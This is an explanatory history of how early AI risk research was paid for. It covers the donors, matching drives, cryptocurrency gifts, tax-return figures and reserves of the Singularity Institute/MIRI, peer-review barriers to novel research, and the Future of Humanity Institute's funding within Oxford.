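# Paying for AI risk research with donations: the Singularity Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

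## Why was there no ordinary research money for AI risk?

AI risk research is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause catastrophic harm and how to prevent it. It is now usually called AI safety, and companies, universities and governments employ people to work on it. In the early 2000s hardly anyone did. Much of the early work came from two small institutes, the Singularity Institute in the United States and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford. Both relied mainly on donations, at a time when public grants funded most academic science.

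The older of the two opened in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The "singularity" is the supposed moment when machines overtake human intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, was one of the institute's founders, according to the EA Forum, a website for effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large US grantmaker that later supported the institute, says its original mission was to help humanity prepare for machines more intelligent than people. For several years that meant explaining the problem, mostly in writing for the general public. In 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it also moved that year from public events, such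 as the Singularity Summit, to mathematical research on "Friendly AI", its name for a highly capable AI whose goals are reliably good for people.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, at first for only three years. Much of what outsiders know about how it worked internally comes from *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a final report by a long-serving researcher there who warns that his account is not unbiased. Bostrom brought together philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists to work on large questions about the future of civilisation, and tried to shield them from ordinary academic pressures. The technology author James Martin gave the first money, through an Oxford school that then bore his full name. AI was one of several concerns. The ethics of human enhancement took up much of the early years, and AI became a major subject only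 after 2009, when Bostrom started a book on existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential). Its chapter on AI grew into his 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*.

Researchers therefore found two ways to work without the usual funders. The Singularity Institute was a charity outside the universities, so it didn't have to satisfy a faculty but couldn't draw on a university's reputation. FHI had Oxford's name, colleagues and rooms, but had to follow the university's rules.

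### How a university pays for research

A university researcher normally relies on a salary and project grants. The university pays the salary to a lecturer or professor in some discipline, expects teaching in return, and leaves part of the working week for research. To get a grant, the researcher sends a funder, such as the US National Science Foundation, a proposal that sets out a question, a method, a team and a budget. The funder sends the proposal for peer review by specialists in the field, who score it. A panel then ranks the proposals, and the funder pays for those at the top of the list until the money runs out. Grants also tend to include overheads, an extra sum that the university keeps for buildings and administration, which gives departments a reason to value researchers who win them.

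Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) report in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* that expert review allocates more than $40 billion a year in research money in the United States. At the time of their study, the National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, accepted fewer than one in six applications, and the National Science Foundation accepted about one in four. They also cite an older finding that between a third and a half of rejected applicants give up that line of research.

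A question like AI risk fits badly into both academic hiring and grant funding. Departments appoint people by discipline, and in 2005 no department was responsible for asking what a machine more intelligent than its makers might do. Sandberg writes that academic funders like to see high existing prestige, a known track record, a clear target and a clear disciplinary home, and that FHI began with none of them. The problem is partly circular, since a track record takes years of salaried work to build, and a discipline needs journals, students and referees, all of which cost money. The first applicant in a new field therefore has to ask for money without the advantages that an established field provides.

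### Do panels mark down new ideas?

Researchers with unusual projects often complain that referees punish novelty, which is hard to check because nobody knows what a rejected project would have achieved. Boudreau and colleagues partly got around this problem by helping to run a real grant competition on endocrine disease at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers as evaluators and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals, giving 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Applicants and evaluators were anonymous to each other, and the evaluators did not know of one another. They scored each proposal from 1 to 10 in whole numbers.

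The team needed a measure of novelty that did not depend on anyone's opinion, so a trained librarian tagged each proposal with about twelve terms from the standard index of medical research. The team then scored each proposal's novelty as the share of its pairs of terms that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of some 21 million articles.

Proposals at the top of the novelty ranking scored 2.67 points lower on a ten-point scale than those at the bottom (standard error 0.64), after the team adjusted for topic, length, references and the applicant's publication record. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among fairly conventional ones, a little more novelty raised the score.

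There are good reasons to be cautious about the 2.67 estimate. Reviewers were assigned to proposals at random, but novelty was not, so novel and conventional proposals may have differed in other ways. The estimate also uses only the 689 of 2,130 pairs for which the team had full information about the applicant. At about fourteen reviews per proposal, that is roughly fifty proposals, which is few for so many controls. Without the controls, the penalty shrinks to 0.25 points with a standard error of 0.20, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Boudreau and colleagues argue that the controls remove distortions that had hidden the effect, and that the effect remained when they added more. But they concede that very novel projects may be worse bets on average. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), an earlier write-up of the same experiment,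 reported a penalty that sounds milder, with one standard deviation more novelty lowering a proposal's expected ranking by 4.5 percentile points.

The experiment also found that evaluators were harsher on proposals closer to their own expertise, by about 1.1 points from the nearest to the furthest, apparently because specialists see more faults. The random assignment supports a causal reading of this result, which complicates the usual story of hostile outsiders. A proposal on AI risk in 2005 would have had no close specialists to read it, so on this evidence its referees might have been kinder than those of a routine proposal, though they might also have marked it down for novelty. The experiment was in medicine, which is a long way from the philosophy of machine intelligence, so its results may not carry over. It makes it plausible that a panel would have marked such a proposal down, but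 a penalty of a point or two cannot by itself explain why the field had next to no public money.

### Dung beetles and human extinction

Bostrom used a chart to show how little attention the subject got. Published in his 2013 paper on existential risk, it compared the number of academic papers on various topics, using 2012 data from the Scopus database. Human extinction had far fewer papers than subjects of much less consequence. The press liked the chart, and Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* repeated his complaint about "less-important topics" and its best-known example, the dung beetle.

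The comparison held up in a sceptical recount. *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* (2019), a post whose writer distrusts arguments from search results, repeated the exercise on Google Scholar in February 2019 for work published since the start of 2018. Dung beetles returned 1,830 results and "human extinction" 449. Adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" raised the second count to 940, and adding asteroids, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts raised it to 1,180. The beetles fell behind only when the search excluded bare citations, which cut their count to 1,080. The writer then read a sample from each side and found that the beetle papers were about beetles, but many of the risk papers had nothing to do with existential risk. With those papers removed, the beetles led again.

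A count like this is fair evidence that few academics were publishing on human extinction under that name, but weak evidence about money. As noted in the 2019 post, governments and others outside academia probably spend far more on preventing human extinction than on dung beetles. The count also misses relevant work that doesn't use the term, such as studies of nuclear war or software reliability. Because it covers extinction from any cause, it can only suggest an upper limit for the academic literature on extinction caused by AI. Bostrom was also not neutral, since he ran an institute that needed donors to fund work on this subject.

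The same post offers an explanation for the gap that doesn't involve prejudice. The number of papers on a topic depends a good deal on how easy it is to start studying it. A student who wants to study dung beetles can take some traps, follow a professor to a national park and start collecting. A student of human extinction had few lists of open questions, few courses and few reliable methods.

### Was AI risk "undone science"?

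In *Undone Science*, Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) define the sociological term "undone science" as areas of research that are "left unfunded, incomplete, or generally ignored" although social movements or civil society groups consider them worth pursuing. They argue that because research is expensive and elites set the agenda for both public and private funders, knowledge tends to follow the assumptions and interests of people who already have power. They allow for exceptions, such as projects that need no outside grant, but add that people who complete undone science may damage their standing.

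AI risk meets the bare definition, since a charity said that the research mattered and the funders of science were not paying for it. But the reasons it went unfunded are less similar to those in the article's leading case. There, environmental groups and a US-Canadian advisory commission wanted government and industry to treat chlorinated chemicals as one suspect class and to develop alternatives, while the chemical industry and the regulators insisted on testing substances one at a time. The industry was powerful and had a product to defend, and the missing research would have helped its opponents. Sandberg describes much milder obstacles to FHI's subjects, namely funders' preference for familiar topics and derision of those that seemed "out there". A funder who thinks a danger is science fiction can decline to pay for research on it without having a motive to suppress it.

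Hess, who co-wrote the article, also ties the idea to conflict with industry in his 2016 book *Undone Science*. He studies movements that try to change whole industries, and he counts entrepreneurs as well as activists among their members. This broader definition of membership fits AI risk better, because the field's donors included people who had made money in technology. Including entrepreneurs also makes the picture of a powerless public facing an elite harder to apply.

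The framework can also account for plain disbelief, without assuming that anyone was protecting an interest. Frickel and colleagues borrow a distinction between "nonknowledge", meaning gaps that people know about and think worth filling, and "negative knowledge", meaning gaps that people think dangerous or not worth filling. The same gap can be both if people judge it differently. Yudkowsky and Bostrom thought this gap was of the highest importance, while a specialist who expected no such machines for centuries would have thought that trying to fill it was a waste of time.

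Two other cases in the article are closer to this history than the quarrel over chlorine. In Louisiana, people living near refineries and chemical plants took their own air samples with cheap equipment instead of waiting for officials to improve monitoring. The Singularity Institute similarly used its own resources to do the research it wanted. The case of a British breast cancer charity is different. Its supporters raised money energetically, but very few of those interviewed wanted any say in what the scientists studied, and research on environmental causes of the disease remained marginal. Donations alone do not get neglected questions answered, because donors can just as easily fund more of what scientists are already doing. Gifts to the Singularity Institute and FHI did support work on a neglected question, because the recipients had chosen it before the money arrived.

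Another possible reason is that nobody knew how to do the research. Frickel and colleagues write of "undoable science" in the chlorine case, where there were too many chemicals to establish the safety of each. With AI risk, the practical problem was that the dangerous machine did not exist, so nobody could experiment on it. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is good evidence of the state of the subject. It is the transcript of a meeting between Yudkowsky, MIRI's director Luke Muehlhauser, and three outsiders (the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky and the researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei). Thirteen years after the institute's founding, Yudkowsky told them that his next task was to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps on Facebook for the first draft. The outsiders took the subject seriously enough to spend an afternoon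 arguing about it, but they still disagreed with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser about basic points of method, including whether mathematicians were the right people for the job and whether safety had to be built into a system from the ground up.

That transcript tips the balance, I would have to be a very stubborn believer in suppression to read it otherwise.

Disbelief and the lack of a method also reinforced each other. Sceptical referees had no worked problem to examine, and few people would spend years producing one for referees who thought the subject absurd.

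### Refused, or never asked?

All this explains why a panel might have rejected a proposal on AI risk. There is little evidence on whether panels received any such proposals, because funders rarely publish the ones they reject and institutes seldom publicize their failed applications.

FHI asked for public money and sometimes got it. In its first major project, ENHANCE, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, FHI and a neighbouring Oxford centre studied the ethics of cognitive enhancement. Sandberg acknowledges that the staff produced the "deliverables" the grant required while trying to protect some space for the questions they cared about. He also quotes a comment from the online forum LessWrong, in which someone speaking for the institute explains that, for lack of private donors, "we have to chase academic funding pots", and that this forces FHI into less relevant work.

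That comment suggests that researchers shaped their proposals to suit funders, so panels never had to reject the subject the researchers would have preferred. Much later, after the success of *Superintelligence*, the European Research Council awarded €2 million for a project on uncertainty and precaution, about how to make decisions when the risks are radically unclear. By then Bostrom had the prestige and track record that funders look for, but the project's stated subject was still only related to AI risk.

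There is even less evidence for the Singularity Institute. Muehlhauser told Karnofsky in their conversation that one of the institute's small pilot projects was "trying out grant writing to see if that works". He did not say whether the funders he had in mind were private foundations or public agencies. But the institute would hardly have described grant writing as an experiment if it had been applying for years. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, he also said that for most of its history the institute had worked on strategy, community-building and training in rationality. Little of this resembles what a science agency pays for. Technical research became the focus only in 2013, partly because, he said, it drew more interest from academics.

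Most likely, the Singularity Institute seldom, if ever, submitted a technical proposal on AI risk to a public funding panel in its first dozen years, and FHI applied mostly under other headings. Rejection letters could show otherwise. Until some are found, the evidence shows only that science funders did not pay for AI risk research, not that they refused to.

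## Who paid for the Singularity Institute, and how secure was the money?

Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute with Yudkowsky in July 2000 and supplied the money to start it. According to Timelines Wiki, the institute began taking outside donations only in April 2001, once it had tax-exempt status as a charity.

Yudkowsky had no salary until 2006. From 2002 to 2005 the institute paid him through grants for AI research, and it stated in its tax returns that no public funds went into them, since he was also an officer of the charity. The Atkinses' own money most likely covered the grants, but the wording of the returns doesn't make this certain.

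In April 2003 he told a mailing list of supporters that the institute needed an executive director and good programmers. It appointed Tyler Emerson director in March 2004. In February 2005 it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, which put it close to people who had recently become rich from the internet.

### Thiel, Tallinn and the matching drives

One donor was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook. He began funding the institute in 2005, according to a book on the AI industry quoted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is 'Someone Like' This AI Doomer*. That winter he led a drive that matched other people's gifts up to $100,000, and in February 2006 he joined the institute's board of advisors.

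In a matching drive, a large donor promises to add a dollar for every dollar that others give, up to a cap and before a deadline. This gives small donors a reason to give now instead of later. The institute used this method repeatedly. In May 2007 it announced a $400,000 challenge backed by Thiel, which Boing Boing reported in *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007). In *Singularity Institute Research Challenge*, Khan (2010) appealed for donations on the last day of another drive, when it was $11,840 short of its $100,000 goal.

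The size of a challenge doesn't reliably show how much its backer paid. The largest gifts of 2007 were $125,000 from Thiel, $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. Together these came to $323,000, most of what the institute raised from the public that year. Thiel gave much less than the full amount of the $400,000 challenge, so either the challenge missed its target, other people's gifts counted towards the total, or some of his money arrived in another year.

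Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped found Skype, became the next important backer. In December 2010 he and Edwin Evans, who ran a mobile software start-up, offered to match up to $125,000 in gifts, as MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010) explained. Donors met the full amount within a month. MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* (2011) earmarked the resulting $250,000 for that year's operations, a sum equal to about a quarter of what the institute spent in 2011.

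Nearly all of this money was unrestricted, meaning the institute could spend it on any part of its work. Donors to the early 2010 drive paid for only two specific papers, and the rest went into general funds.

Small gifts also mattered for a legal reason. To keep its status as a public charity, a US organisation normally has to get a substantial share of its support from the general public, and only a limited part of each very large gift counts towards that share. During one $125,000 drive, supporters heard that the institute was running short of public support, and that more small donations would allow it to accept more from its major backers.

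### The accounts from 2010 to 2024

US charities have to file a public tax return, Form 990, each year. The figures in the table below come from *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a summary of the institute's returns published by the investigative newsroom ProPublica. Net assets are what the institute owned minus what it owed. The last column divides net assets by the year's spending to show how many years the institute could have continued at that rate with no income.

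| Year | Revenue ($m) | Contributions ($m) | Spending ($m) | Net assets at year end ($m) | Years of spending covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.7 |
| 2011 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.5 |
| 2012 | 1.63 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 2013 | 1.72 | 1.33 | 0.70 | 1.78 | 2.5 |
| 2014 | 1.13 | 1.24 | 0.95 | 2.19 | 2.3 |
| 2015 | 1.66 | 1.58 | 1.65 | 2.26 | 1.4 |
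| 2016 | 2.36 | 2.28 | 1.76 | 3.10 | 1.8 |
| 2017 | 5.94 | 5.85 | 2.12 | 7.65 | 3.6 |
| 2018 | 5.71 | 5.52 | 3.66 | 8.91 | 2.4 |
| 2019 | 4.76 | 4.55 | 6.05 | 8.62 | 1.4 |
| 2020 | 7.84 | 7.63 | 7.72 | 9.56 | 1.2 |
| 2021 | 25.56 | 25.77 | 6.81 | 29.61 | 4.4 |
| 2022 | 1.91 | 1.60 | 5.33 | 23.76 | 4.5 |
| 2023 | 1.86 | 1.20 | 6.88 | 19.66 | 2.9 |
| 2024 | 1.53 | 0.60 | 6.51 | 15.24 | 2.3 |

Contributions made up 94% of the institute's $65.5 million in revenue over these fifteen years. In 2014 and 2021 they exceeded total revenue because the institute sold assets at a loss. The assets were probably cryptocurrencies that lost value between donation and sale.

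The organisation was very small for much of the period. It spent about $8 million in the seven years to 2016, slightly more than the $7.7 million it spent in 2020 alone.

### What the Singularity Summit earned

The institute's only sizeable source of earned income was the Singularity Summit, an annual conference it started in 2006 with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In 2008 the institute began charging for registration and accepting sponsors. In 2011 the Summit brought in $282,134 of programme income, about 30% of the institute's total revenue of $946,356.

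The Summit was worth more to the institute as publicity than as income, because conferences are expensive. Staff said early in 2011 that it made only a slight profit. If that year's event roughly broke even, taking it out of the accounts leaves about $674,000 of spending and $664,000 of gifts, so donations had to pay for almost everything else the institute did.

Singularity University, a Silicon Valley education business, announced in December 2012 that it was buying the Summit. Programme income fell from $295,086 that year to $1,203 the next. The institute also received about $698,000 from asset sales over the two years. Some of that may well have come from selling the Summit, but the summary figures don't identify what was sold, and sales of donated shares would appear under the same heading. With the conference gone, spending almost halved in 2013, and MIRI ended that year with enough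 money to cover more than a year's costs, for the first time in the period the table covers.

### How much came from Thiel?

In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff for GiveWell, a charity evaluator he had co-founded, and published his notes. The staff said they spent around $500,000 a year. They said they had brought in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel. On those figures, Thiel supplied between 36% and 50% of the institute's income.

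Both sides agreed that the numbers were rough, and the 2010 tax return suggests that they were too low. Revenue that year was $914,898, contributions were $756,002 and spending was $644,669. If Thiel's $250,000 all arrived in 2010, it was 33% of contributions and 27% of revenue. The staff may have meant the twelve months before the interview, which would change these percentages a little.

Even the lower share is a lot for one donor, but the institute could have covered its 2010 costs without Thiel's gift. Its surplus would have fallen from $270,229 to about $20,000, leaving it almost nothing to save. It might also have lost other gifts, since his name and matching offers had helped to attract them.

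Some of the institute's other work also brought in donations. A programme for visiting fellows cost about $15,000 a month, and staff told Karnofsky that it had "almost paid for itself in terms of donations". According to Timelines Wiki, at least four of the major donors of 2013 first came across the institute through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction.

### Low pay and no year's reserve

Pay was modest for one of the most expensive parts of the United States. In the same interview, staff reported yearly salaries of about $80,000 for Yudkowsky, $60,000 for the president, Michael Vassar, $50,000 for the chief operating officer and $36,000 for the researcher Anna Salamon. Three others, two of them researchers, received room and board plus $1,500 a month, and the remaining fellows received only room and board.

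This saved money, but the institute had little in reserve. At the end of 2010 it had net assets of $439,831, enough for about eight months of spending. A year later it had enough for less than six months. Unlike a university lecturer, who still has a salary when a grant runs out, the institute's staff could have lost theirs if two or three wealthy donors had a bad year or changed their minds.

The Singularity Institute's staff told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for more funding, though they liked to keep a slight surplus for conferences and possible hires. They said a full project to build Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. MIRI's budget had reached that level by 2018, but MIRI was spending it on mathematical research, not on building an AI.

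### The theft of 2009

The reserve was thin partly because a contractor had misappropriated $118,803, a loss the institute reported in its tax return for 2009. This was nearly a fifth of the year's gross receipts, which the chief operating officer gave as $631,794, and it seems to have wiped out the year's surplus. Amy Willey Labenz, an intern who had joined in September, found the discrepancies in November, according to Timelines Wiki.

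A press account of an arrest that December put the loss at $51,000, less than half the later figure. The institute may have found more money missing after it first went to the police, but it hasn't publicly explained the difference. It pressed criminal charges and eventually recovered some of the money.

The institute's financial controls had been weak. The contractor's job required access to the accounts, and nobody else was checking them closely enough. Afterwards the institute limited that access to its president and chief operating officer. Board members could view the accounts online and reviewed the transactions at their monthly meetings. The institute also made Willey Labenz its chief compliance officer and, a few months later, chief operating officer.

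Reliance on donors may have made the theft easier, though it didn't cause it, since small organisations of every kind lose money this way. A university has a finance office that monitors its research accounts, while a small charity funded by general gifts has only the checks it sets up itself. The earliest outside accountant's report listed in MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* is for 2012, and the first full audit is for 2016.

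The board had also changed by 2011. Three of its five members were large recent donors, and the other two were Vassar and Yudkowsky. The donors had a strong motive to watch how the staff spent their money. But the institute had already persuaded them, so they were better placed to notice missing money than to question whether the research was any good. Donors kept this role after the institute was renamed. Evans, who had matched gifts with Tallinn, is listed as chairman in the 2014 tax return and still held the post in 2022.

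### Thiel changes his mind

MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, lists the Thiel Foundation as a past supporter with a lifetime total of $1,627,000. Past supporters are donors who have given less than $500 in the last five years, so the foundation has given almost nothing since the spring of 2021. It may have stopped much earlier.

Thiel later described losing faith in the people he had funded, in a talk at the Oxford Union that is partly transcribed in a New Savanna blog post, *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023). He recalled that in the early 2000s the institute had wanted to speed up technology while being a little careful about it. When he got back in touch around 2015, people there no longer seemed to be pushing AI as hard, and the place reminded him of an "escapist Burning Man camp". He thought it had gone from transhumanism,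 the hope of using technology to surpass human limits, to something close to Luddism. He took a 2022 post in which Yudkowsky despaired of solving the problem of AI risk in time as confirmation.

By 2025 Thiel was harsher. In lecture recordings that the Washington Post obtained and Gizmodo described, he said a modern Antichrist would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky.

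The disagreement was about the institute's purpose. Thiel had wanted machine intelligence to arrive safely and soon, and the people he funded came to think it was arriving too fast. Because his gifts were unrestricted, they could follow their research to a conclusion he disliked without breaking any agreement, and he was equally free to stop giving. A project grant gives both sides less freedom, since the researcher has to stay with the project and the funder normally pays until the end of the term.

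Thiel's departure seems to have done little financial damage, though much depends on when it happened. His memory of 2015 comes from a talk about eight years later, and the later quarrel may have influenced it. By 2015 MIRI had other supporters. Soares (2015) reported in *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* that 263 donors had given $631,957, the most any MIRI fundraiser had raised. In 2016 MIRI took in $2.36 million, more than Thiel's foundation has given it in total. Losing Thiel in 2010 would have been far more serious.

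### The cryptocurrency gifts

Large cryptocurrency gifts began around January 2014, when Jed McCaleb, who created the currency Ripple, gave MIRI $500,000 in Ripple. That was about 40% of the year's contributions. In 2017 an anonymous investor gave $1.01 million in ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, and Ethereum's inventor, Vitalik Buterin, gave another $763,970.

Tax is one reason donors give cryptocurrency. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, reported that Tallinn kept most of his wealth in cryptocurrency. Tallinn said that if he had converted his coins into cash before making a gift to a London AI company, he would have had to pay capital gains tax and would have had less to give. The same reasoning applies to any donor whose coins have risen steeply in price, as most large holders' coins would have during a boom.

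MIRI's income therefore began to rise and fall with a volatile market. Its fundraiser at the end of 2017 raised over $2.5 million from more than 300 donors, including Buterin. MIRI also received the maximum $300,000 from a separate matching challenge (MIRI, 2017). A year later 348 donors gave $951,817, and in 2019 about 260 gave $601,120. The amount raised had changed much more than the number of donors.

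Grants from Open Philanthropy made up for some of this. It gave $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million over three years from 2017, $2.1 million over two years from 2019, and $7.7 million over two years from 2020. The multi-year grants gave MIRI a new kind of security, because it could now hire people based on money it expected to receive two years later. MIRI's spending more than tripled between 2017 and 2020.

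In May 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave MIRI 3,001 tokens in MakerDAO, a project built on Ethereum, and MIRI sold them for $15,592,829. MIRI announced the gift in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), along with a surprise gift from Buterin of ether worth $4,378,159. The two donors supplied more than three-quarters of that year's $25.8 million in contributions.

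The anonymous donor allowed MIRI to spend no more than $2.5 million of the money in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million became available in 2025. This kept MIRI from spending the proceeds of one lucky sale too quickly and made them more like a five-year grant.

MIRI lists lifetime donations of $15.9 million from Open Philanthropy and $5.4 million from Buterin. Together with the MakerDAO gift, these come to about $37 million, or about 60% of the $61.6 million in contributions MIRI received from 2010 to 2024. The share is approximate because the lifetime totals run to April 2026.

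### Three years of deficits

MIRI's revenue fell from $25.6 million in 2021 to $1.9 million in 2022 and stayed low. It ran deficits of $3.4 million, $5.0 million and $5.0 million over the next three years, a total of $13.4 million.

These deficits are partly a result of bookkeeping, because MIRI counted the whole MakerDAO gift as revenue in 2021 but could spend only a fixed amount of it each year. From 2022 to 2024 it could spend $7.5 million of the gift, enough to cover more than half of the deficits. The 2021 surplus of $18.8 million was larger than all three deficits combined, so MIRI was spending money it had already raised. In 2022 its net assets also fell by $2.4 million more than the deficit, probably because its investments lost value.

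The fall in new gifts is harder to dismiss. Contributions dropped every year and reached $595,907 in 2024, the lowest figure in the table and less than in 2011, when the institute spent under $1 million. The fall was partly MIRI's own choice, because it had stopped asking for donations. It had planned a formal fundraiser for 2024, its first since 2019, but did not hold it because it still had just over two years of reserves (MIRI, 2024).

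The tax return supports that estimate. MIRI had net assets of $15.24 million at the end of 2024 and spent $6.51 million that year. At that rate, with no income, the money would have lasted 2.34 years, until about the end of April 2027. If revenue had stayed at the 2024 level of $1.5 million, MIRI would have lost about $5 million a year and run out early in 2028.

Pay was no longer low by this time. MIRI paid Yudkowsky $599,970 in 2024, about 9% of its spending that year, compared with $188,233 in 2022 and $125,000 in 2018. It had paid Edward Kmett, a well-known programmer, almost the same amount in 2021. Salaries this high let a nonprofit compete with technology companies for staff, but they also use up its reserve faster when few new gifts are coming in.

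### Fundraising in 2025 and 2026

MIRI held its next fundraiser in December 2025. After about 2022, it had turned from technical research to warning the public and policymakers about superintelligence, and it didn't know how many of its earlier funders would support this work (MIRI, 2025). It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and end the year with $10 million in reserve. Its middle estimate for the 2026 budget was $8 million. It wanted two years of spending in reserve, or $16 million, so it set a fundraising target of $6 million.

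The drive raised a little over half of that. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, more than two-thirds of it on or after Christmas Day. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme, added $1.6 million in matching money. At least some of the fund's money comes from Tallinn. Aaronson's *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022) describes how Tallinn gave him $200,000 to distribute through it. So fifteen years after the Tallinn-Evans challenge, MIRI was probably still using Tallinn's money to match small gifts.

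This was the best result of any MIRI fundraiser. But the number of donors was about the same as in 2018, and only about a third higher than in the summer of 2015, when MIRI was spending less than a quarter as much per year. More than half of the 2025 donors were new, so new donors had mostly replaced lapsed ones rather than increasing the total. The 155 returning donors gave 62% of the money. MIRI suggested that falling cryptocurrency prices in late 2025 may also have reduced donations.

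In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to reach the target, and soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. MIRI says all this support roughly tripled its reserves. The drive and the two later gifts came to $16.3 million, which brings the $10 million MIRI had expected to hold to about $26 million, or a little over three years at the planned budget.

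Moskovitz's gift was about 61% of the new money. His foundation, Good Ventures, is the main funder of Open Philanthropy, so the largest gift of 2026 came from the same fortune as most of MIRI's earlier grant income.

MIRI now lists twelve contributors of at least $500,000 each. Half of them invested in Ethereum, created cryptocurrencies or, like Tallinn, have kept most of their wealth in cryptocurrency. The list is incomplete, since it names neither Moskovitz nor the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The one new anonymous entry for 2026, also an Ethereum investor, is probably the donor of the $2.9 million. MIRI has had 4,872 contributors since it was founded, but early in 2026 two of them determined whether it would have enough money for less than two years or for more than three.

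## How did the Future of Humanity Institute pay its way inside Oxford?

FHI's donors mostly gave to the University of Oxford, which employed FHI's staff, kept its accounts and made the final decision on whom it could hire. MIRI's donors, by contrast, gave to a charity whose board could decide how to spend the money. FHI belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, so a humanities department handled its grants and contracts. For about a decade FHI struggled to find money it could use freely, and after 2018 it had plenty but had trouble getting permission to spend it.

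### James Martin's gift

In 2005 James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, the largest gift in the university's history up to then. Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, describes how a little of it reached Bostrom. Julian Savulescu, another Oxford philosopher interested in human enhancement, told Bostrom that Martin planned to pay for research on the future, and Bostrom made his case to the university's fundraising office. According to institute lore, Bostrom and Martin also sat side by side at a dinner for donors, though Bostrom can't remember which dinner happened when. Ough mentions no panel of referees, and Martin's personal interest made up for FHI's lack of an academic discipline and a track record.

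Martin's first grant, with its extensions, came to £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, according to Sandberg. That was less than 2% of what he gave Oxford and averaged under £200,000 a year. FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its early years. In 2011 it won another £1.2 million from the Martin School, for 2012 to 2014, to study long-range technological change and its effects on society. A private donor added £225,000.

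The table below lists FHI's main income. The figures are Sandberg's, except for the last three rows, which follow Open Philanthropy's own grant pages.

| Funder | Period | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin School | 2006–2012 | £1.3m | Founding and running FHI |
| European Union (ENHANCE) | 2006–2008 | Not stated | Ethics of human enhancement |
| Martin School | 2012–2014 | £1.2m | Effects of future technology |
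| Private donor | 2012–2014 | £225,000 | Supplement to the grant above |
| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9m | Shared risk models in insurance |
| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £760,000 | Various |
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8m | AI research |
| European Research Council | By early 2017 | €2m | Decisions under radical uncertainty |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6m | Reserves and junior staff |
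| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | Up to £13.4m | AI, biosecurity, strategy and training |
| Open Philanthropy, six smaller grants | From 2016 | $6.2m | Mostly early-career researchers |

### Do the percentages add up?

Sandberg says that between 2005 and 2016 FHI got 60% of its funding from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin, a company that sells insurance to other insurers, and 20% from private donors. The amounts he gives are close to these shares. The school's £2.5 million, Amlin's £0.9 million and the individuals' £760,000 are 60%, 22% and 18% of the £4.16 million total. He doesn't make clear whether the £760,000 includes the £225,000 supplement. If it doesn't, the shares are 57%, 21% and 22%.

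But the split seems to leave out the European Union's money for ENHANCE, the European Research Council's €2 million, and the $1.8 million that FHI researchers won from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. FHI probably spent most of the last two grants after 2016, which may explain why they were left out. ENHANCE ended in 2008, so timing can't explain its omission, but the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, FHI's neighbour and partner in the project, may have held the money. The two later grants were worth very roughly £2.7 million at the exchange rates of the time, and counting them in full would cut the Martin School's share to about 36%.

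Another funder's description also suggests that the split is incomplete. Open Philanthropy (2017) put FHI's yearly income at about £1 million and said most of it came from academic grants, which were "lumpy and hard to predict". Sandberg's £4.16 million averages only about £350,000 a year. FHI had grown considerably by 2017, so its income may have been far below £1 million for most of the period, but it must also have had grants that the percentages don't cover.

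Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed FHI from 2011, gave a third account in *Donating to MIRI vs FHI vs CEA vs CFAR*, a LessWrong discussion from around Christmas 2013. He told potential donors that about 80% of FHI's funding came from industry and academic grants, and about 20% from philanthropy. This is probably consistent with Sandberg's account, even though Sandberg credits most of the money to a philanthropist's school. If Ó hÉigeartaigh counted the Martin School as an academic funder, its 60% and Amlin's 20% make up his 80%.

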